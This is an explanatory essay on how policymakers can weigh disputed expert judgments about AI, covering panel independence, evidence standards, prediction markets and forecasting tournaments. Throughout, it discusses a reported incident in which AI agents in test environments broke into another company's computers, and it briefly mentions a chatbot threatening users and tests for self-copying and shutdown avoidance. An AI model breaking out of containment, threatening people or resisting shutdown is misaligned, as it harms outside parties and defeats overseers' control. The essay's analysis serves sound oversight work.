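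An official who relies on a panel has to trust whoever chose its members. The FDA can add temporary members to a committee for a particular meeting, which gives it a chance to pick people who share its view. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted 658 temporary and 657 permanent voting members at 88 meetings. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's later action 88 percent of the time and the permanent members' majority 81 percent of the time. That gap could mean the agency picked sympathetic advisers, but it could easily be due to chance.

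The two international AI reports also have contributors in common. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 international report. The UN panel also cites that report to support several of its claims. When the two reports agree, officials should therefore treat them as closer to one opinion than two, as in the earlier calculation about experts who repeat each other.

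Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticized the panel a week after it published the report. They point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. UN rules require members to disclose their interests, but the panel has not published these disclosures, so outsiders cannot check them. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

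Tucker and colleagues say they have found no evidence that donors or companies control the panel. They also object that its estimates of AI's abilities rely heavily on figures from developers or groups close to them, even though the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems. Dignum served on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is an unlikely opponent of the idea.

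Their most important complaint is about how the report handles disagreement. The General Assembly asked the panel to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. The preliminary report describes disputes among economists about growth and jobs. It also presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not say whether any members objected, who they were, or what they objected to.

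Leaving out a minority's estimate can matter a great deal when the subject is a rare disaster. Suppose 36 of a panel's 40 members put the chance of a disaster at 1 percent and the other four put it at 40 percent. The members' average estimate is 4.9 percent, nearly five times the majority's figure, yet a report could truthfully say that the panel broadly agrees the disaster is very unlikely. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know the minority's estimate too.

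According to Bommasani, the IPCC handles disagreement better. Its authors try to reach agreement through argument rather than by voting. If they fail, they describe the competing interpretations, and their reports include comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. Critics still say the search for consensus leads the IPCC to play down extreme outcomes, because scientists find it easier to agree on a middle estimate.

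### Whether to wait for strong evidence

Reviews take time, and policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may allow harm to occur first. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the preliminary report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was his own advice, since the panel is not allowed to recommend policies.

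California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. That year, Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that have already happened are also easier to study than those that have not. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes.

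Casper and colleagues add that industries have previously used calls for more evidence to delay rules. In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose them. A version published in July 2025 lists several of the authors' company roles. The ties are a reason to check the argument, but they do not refute it.

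Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, such as by banning a use, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, such as by making them register models, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

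Companies have a reason not to write problems down unless the law requires them to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later help someone sue. If a law required developers to record safety alarms and what staff did about them, a company could no longer protect itself by keeping no records.

Opponents say that paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised much of what they propose, and that if stricter rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. Their first answer is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the work.

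The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The article that Casper and colleagues criticize also called for a registry and incident reporting, though it did not say what regulators should do. How much evidence a rule needs depends largely on its cost. Suppose an incident-reporting rule costs companies $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million loss if a suspected danger is real. On expected costs alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of that loss this year without it is more than 2 percent. A ban that costs $60 million and prevents the same loss needs a chance of more than 60 percent.

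The burden a rule places on developers is also a better guide to how much evidence it needs than whether it is labeled "process" regulation. Casper and colleagues would have to apply that label to a law that made developers test AI agents on isolated networks, because it would govern how they work. But stricter containment slowed OpenAI's research after the break-in, so such a law needs stronger evidence than a reporting rule. The evidence from July may be strong enough.

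### The proposal for a consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani wants NeurIPS to build the consensus that he thinks AI policy lacks. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, so it can bring together researchers who rarely meet, and its reputation would give officials a reason to trust the result. He thinks the International AI Safety Report is already too large a task to take on consensus-building as well, and that governments' AI summits are too political. He made this proposal before the UN panel existed, and later added that the panel's role was unclear and might be in jeopardy after remarks by President Trump.

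He proposes starting with small trials. A standing group would work on disputed questions throughout the year, and a special track would invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence. The conference would also hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event to find out how much they agree.

Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions that laws already depend on. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to test their models with methods that reflect "the state of the art," but researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. They also disagree about whether to regulate models according to the amount of computing used in training.

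Bommasani argues that disagreement among AI researchers need not rule out consensus reports. Some experts predicted that AI would replace all human labor by 2027, while others expect it to develop like earlier important technologies. He says that climate scientists also disagreed sharply before the IPCC's long effort, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things or on which studies would reduce their uncertainty.

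The comparison with climate science is only partly reassuring, because the IPCC has been working since 1988 and AI changes much faster than the climate. There is better evidence that opponents can work together. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor have disagreed in public about how much evidence AI rules need, but all three belonged to the writing group of the 2026 international report. That shows they could contribute to one review of the research, although, according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent any individual writer's views.

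NeurIPS also has a conflict of interest, since it depends heavily on AI companies for money and many of their employees attend. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at the 2023 conference, according to Casper and colleagues. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this the way it manages conflicts among paper reviewers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, while a company that employs hundreds of participants would have an interest in almost every question about AI regulation.

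The proposed surveys would help officials sooner than the rest of the proposal. After the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had counted how many researchers thought training was a major cause and how many blamed containment alone. A survey could provide those numbers within weeks. If respondents also reported whether they work for a developer and which evidence they had examined themselves, officials could see how much of the agreement was independent.

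## Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and adversarial collaboration

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets reward people for being right, whereas researchers who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong. In a tournament, participants give probabilities for future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability.

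Modern forecasting tournaments owe much to research prompted by expert disagreement. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected, credentialed analysts disagreed deeply about the Cold War. He went on to study forecasters by scoring their predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a US intelligence research agency sponsored a tournament from 2011 to 2015 that identified people and methods much more accurate than the baselines. Forecasters with the best records in such tournaments are known as superforecasters.

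### How an automated market maker sets prices

An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller at the same moment, and few people want to bet on whether an AI company will have another security failure. The economist Robin Hanson solved this with an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. Hanson (2007) explains the method in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The program keeps count of the shares it has sold in each outcome and calculates a total:

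C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

- **qᵢ** is the number of shares sold in outcome *i*. Each share pays $1 if that outcome happens.
- **b** is a number the organizer chooses. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price.
- **C** is the running total. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it.

The current price of an outcome is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression for all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 100 percent.

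Suppose a regulator sets b at 100 and opens a market on whether a company's AI agents will break into someone else's computers next year. Before anyone trades, C is 100 × ln(1 + 1), or 69.3, and the price of "yes" is 50 percent. A trader then buys 50 "yes" shares, which raises C to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or 97.4. The trader pays the increase, $28.10, or about 56 cents a share. The price of "yes" is now 1.65 ÷ 2.65, or 62 percent. If the agents break in, the trader collects $50 and makes about $22.

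The next share costs 62 cents, so a trader who thinks the chance is 62 percent has no reason to buy more. Someone who thinks it is 80 percent should keep buying until the price reaches 80 cents.

Hanson showed that this is equivalent to paying each trader for improving on the last forecast. A trader's final profit is b × ln(new price ÷ old price), where both prices are for the outcome that happened. In the example, that is 100 × ln(0.62 ÷ 0.50), or about $22 again. A trader who agrees with the current price earns nothing by repeating it.

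With two outcomes, the regulator also cannot lose more than b × ln 2, which is $69 here, however many people trade.

### Turning rival causes into different predictions

Traders in a prediction market cannot bet directly on why the Hugging Face break-in happened, because a contract needs an observable event to settle it. A regulator could open a market on whether a court will blame OpenAI's training methods, but traders would be predicting the court's decision, and the court may be wrong.

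Rival causes can still imply different futures. Suppose OpenAI repairs the isolation of its test environments. If weak isolation caused the break-in, another incident next year should be unlikely, say 10 percent. If training caused it, the models still have the tendency, and the chance might be 60 percent. Let *x* be the probability that training was the cause. The chance of another incident is then:

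0.60x + 0.10(1 − x)

If the market price is 45 percent, *x* is (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 70 percent.

That answer depends on several assumptions. One of the two explanations must be true and the other false. OpenAI must really have repaired the isolation and changed nothing else that matters. Traders must accept the 10 and 60 percent figures, and the price must match what they believe. The public must also hear about any incident. Small changes make a large difference:

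| Change to the example | Implied probability that training was the cause |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| If isolation was the cause, the chance of another incident is 30%, not 10% | 50% |
| If training was the cause, the chance is 50%, not 60% | 88% |
| Traders expect a quarter of incidents to stay secret | 100% |

In the last row, a 45 percent chance of a *public* incident implies a 60 percent chance of an incident, the same chance the training explanation predicts.

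The weakest assumption is that only one explanation is true, because the evidence suggests that isolation and training both contributed. If the chance of another incident were 35 percent when both had contributed, a market price of 45 percent would be consistent with any probability from 40 to 70 percent that training alone was responsible.

Another incident would raise the probability that training was the cause from 70 to 93 percent, while a year without one would lower it only to 51 percent. Officials would therefore be wrong to treat a year without incidents as proof that the repair had dealt with the cause.

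The calculation is most useful before anyone trades, because the rival experts have to state their probabilities to do it. If the engineer who blames isolation and the engineer who blames training both put the chance of another incident at 40 percent, a bet on that event can't help the official choose between their explanations, and the official needs a different question.

### Bets that depend on a policy

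Hanson's rule also allows conditional bets, which matter more to a legislator. A trader can bet that an incident will occur if the company isolates its agents, and the bet is void if the company does not isolate them. The market can then have one price for an incident with isolation and another for an incident without it.

The difference between those prices may not be the effect of isolation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a market on whether the economy will be worse if Democrats win an election. The market may predict a worse economy only because voters turn to Democrats when the economy is already bad.

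Companies could have the same reason for isolating their agents. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that staff see new warning signs. If they do, the company isolates its agents 80 percent of the time, and the chance of an incident is 40 percent with isolation and 60 percent without. If they don't, the company isolates its agents 20 percent of the time, and the chance is 5 percent with isolation and 10 percent without. Isolation lowers the risk in both cases. But traders who understood all this would price an incident at 33 percent with isolation and 20 percent without, because isolation is a sign that staff have seen warning signs.

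A bet on a controlled test avoids the problem. If a laboratory decides at random which agents to isolate, warning signs cannot influence the choice. Traders could bet on the difference in outcomes between the isolated agents and the others before the laboratory publishes its results.

Alexander thinks AI forecasters may help where markets cannot, since they can cheaply make estimates for hundreds of combinations of conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, is testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes. An investigator could similarly restart a saved copy of an AI model with one safeguard added.

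### How accurate markets have been

Prediction markets have a good record on ordinary questions. Hanson cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and election markets in Iowa that were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. A study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

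Scientific replication is closer to what officials need because it tests whether a technical claim holds up when someone else checks it. In 2015 the economist Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers bet on whether 44 published psychology findings would hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Counting a final price above 50 percent as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 71 percent of the 41 replications that had been finished, compared with 58 percent for a survey of the same people before trading.

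The advantage is smaller than it looks. Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so someone who predicted "no" every time would have been right 61 percent of the time. The average price was 55 percent, so traders overestimated how likely the findings were to replicate.

In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. The markets were right 73 percent of the time. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.56 for a simple average of survey answers. An official who needs a quick estimate could therefore get most of the benefit of a market by asking knowledgeable people privately and averaging their answers.

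The same approach could help a regulator decide which company claims to test first. For each safety result a developer reports, fifty outside researchers could estimate the chance that an independent laboratory would confirm it. The regulator could then start with the results that received the lowest estimates.

### The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first.

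Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

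The four results in the table all depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to evidence of one good forecast by the experts than of four. Multiplying the figures together makes the experts' forecasts about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters', but this overstates the evidence for the experts because it treats the results as independent.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

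Two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue, beat the typical participant in either group. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than the typical participant's, but it did not beat the trend formula.

The organizers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whom to trust about the distant future. The average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. But the participants with better short-term records did not consistently hold either view. A track record can therefore help an official choose between experts on next year's AI capabilities, but so far it helps little in judging the chance of a catastrophe decades away.

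### The expert panel since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's ongoing survey, which asks computer scientists, economists and other specialists for forecasts about AI each month. The survey also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Most panelists expected AI to manage a three-hour software task 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

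Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to stress the misses. He also counted his own misses, including the 7 percent chance he had given that AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to such a problem in September 2026.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The same people could therefore greatly underestimate what models can do and still be about right on how much AI changes the economy. Harm from AI failures depends on both, so an official should not assume that forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities also underestimate the damage.

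### Bringing worried and unworried forecasters together

Participants in the 2022 tournament tried for months to persuade one another and barely changed their views. In adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance which findings would change their minds, then look for those findings together. The institute tried this with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. The worried group initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent (cited in Lohn, 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*).

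The participants did not converge. According to the institute's 2024 report, one of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow their gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

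The groups did learn where they differed. Skeptics tended to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient, while the worried group expected abrupt shifts. They also disagreed about whether governments could coordinate. The skeptics put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, so part of the disagreement was about timing.

Invented numbers show why agreeing on a decisive question may not bring people together:

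| | Worried forecaster | Skeptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that testers find the dangerous ability by 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find it | 40% | 5.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 10% | 0.5% |

If testers find the ability, both forecasters become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 24 points to 34.5. An official would still have a reason to give the worried forecaster's other views more weight, because that forecaster had thought the finding five times as likely as the skeptic did.

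Adversarial collaboration suits disputes about a past AI failure better than disputes about the fate of humanity, because evidence about a past failure can arrive in weeks. The engineers who disagree about how much the shared message board mattered could design the test together, agreeing on the number of agents, the instructions, what counts as a break-in, and which result would lead each of them to concede.

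Adversarial collaboration needs two willing people, and a company facing a lawsuit may forbid its engineers to take part. A regulator could require participation before letting the company resume its tests.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

Officials may soon be able to ask an AI system for these forecasts. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' scores on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI.

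Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating. AI systems have improved since then, and the institute has to estimate how the old human forecasts would compare on new questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

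A separate problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due for about half the questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market's price on the due date. None beat it convincingly after a correction for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Most entrants would have scored higher by copying the older price they had seen. An official who consults a market may therefore learn little more from an AI forecaster that has seen the market's price.

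Direct contests between human and AI forecasters avoid the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of its best human forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it trailed by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four human professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

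AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people on the questions in these tests, and most of those questions resolve soon and have clear answers. Questions about policy may be harder for them. About a year ago the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, and the experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

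AI forecasting systems are also products of the industry they would be used to assess. Google DeepMind and xAI are among the companies whose systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench. A regulator that wants a forecast about one of those companies' models should not rely only on that company's system.

### Thin trading, manipulation and insiders

A market on an obscure question may attract almost no traders. Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin-market problem and links it to a second problem, that betting against strangers is irrational for most people because one side's gain is the other's loss. The automated market maker helps with both because the organizer's subsidy lets informed traders profit without anyone else betting against them.

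The subsidy must still be large enough to pay for research. With b at 100, a trader who knew the answer for certain could make at most $69 from a market that opened at 50 percent, which is too little to pay an engineer to spend a week reading logs. With b at 100,000, the maximum is about $69,000, and the regulator would have to be willing to lose that much on one question.

A company that wanted to look safe could try to push down the market price of an incident, and a competitor could push it up. If the true chance is 45 percent and a competitor drives the price from 45 to 80 percent in a market with the liquidity parameter b set to 100, the competitor would spend about $101 on shares and lose about $30 on average. Whoever traded the price back down to 45 percent would expect to make that $30, which gives other traders a reason to correct the manipulation, but only if someone better informed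 notices it. A company facing an expensive law could afford to lose $30, or even $3,000 in a market a hundred times larger, if the distorted price lasted through the day of a vote. Officials should therefore use the average price over several weeks.

Insiders are a harder problem. An employee who had read the company's internal warnings could trade on them, which would make the price more accurate and give outsiders information the company had not disclosed. But the employee might also decide whether to report an incident, and a bet that there will be no incident would give them a reason to keep quiet about one. The organizers could bar anyone able to cause, prevent or report the event, though they would have trouble enforcing the ban against anonymous traders.

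### Who decides what happened

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. Alexander complains that prediction markets constantly try to take advantage of their users by gaming these criteria. Words such as "incident" can lead to disputes. If an agent reads a file on another company's server but copies nothing, bettors on both sides can argue that they won.

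A question with a narrow definition prevents such disputes but may not measure what officials care about. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) describe a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast was 96 percent, but the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider too weak a standard to mean much for policy.

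For AI failures, the organizers could name a neutral judge and base the rule on something the judge can observe. The rule could require, for example, "unauthorized access to a computer outside the company, confirmed by that computer's owner." In July, Hugging Face found the break-in without OpenAI's help, so this rule would not have depended on OpenAI's honesty.

### The case against risk probabilities

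Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or to a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither exists for extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as guesses. They add that a government must be able to explain why it is restricting people's freedom, and that an unexplained estimate doesn't do this.

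A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because overestimating such dangers barely affects the score, though underestimating them can worsen it severely. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 percent. That forecaster could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. With the logarithmic score, the type used in Hanson's market, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

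The tournament results support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in one respect, since short-term accuracy did not predict views on extinction. The results fit less well with their claim that anyone who gave the estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because the experts have been more accurate on the AI questions that have since resolved.

Their objection also applies much less to failures like the one in July. Break-ins by AI agents can recur, outsiders can sometimes detect them, and a year is long enough to check a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build up a track record on them.

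Officials who reject every estimate still have to decide. Doing nothing is reasonable only if the danger is small enough or the remedy costly enough, which is an implicit judgment about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates, including very low ones. This works for cheap measures such as incident reporting, but it does not settle whether to adopt an expensive measure that is worthwhile if the probability of harm is 5 percent and wasteful if it is 0.05 percent.

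Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would keep numerical estimates but ask for more than one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know that one side in six has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 17 percent. As many as four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of rolling a star is 67 percent. Someone who asked you only for a probability might hear 33 percent, based on the three sides you have seen, and would not learn that you had seen only half the die.

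An expert can express a forecast as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Lohn points out that a 25 percent probability is consistent with both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert who gives the first set has strong evidence that the event is unlikely, while one who gives the second knows almost nothing. A single market price does not show this difference either.

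Lohn's method also suits questions about the cause of a past failure, which markets cannot price directly. Suppose a witness says there is a 75 percent chance that training caused the July break-in. A senator could ask how strong the evidence is for and against training as the cause. If the answer were [0.3, 0.1, 0.6], the 0.6 would mean that most of the question is still open, and the senator could ask which records would reduce it.

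These numbers are as subjective as any other estimate and harder to score, because an expert who always claims to be mostly ignorant can never be badly wrong. To compensate, officials can also ask each expert for ordinary probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year, such as the result of a planned rerun, and publish the scores.
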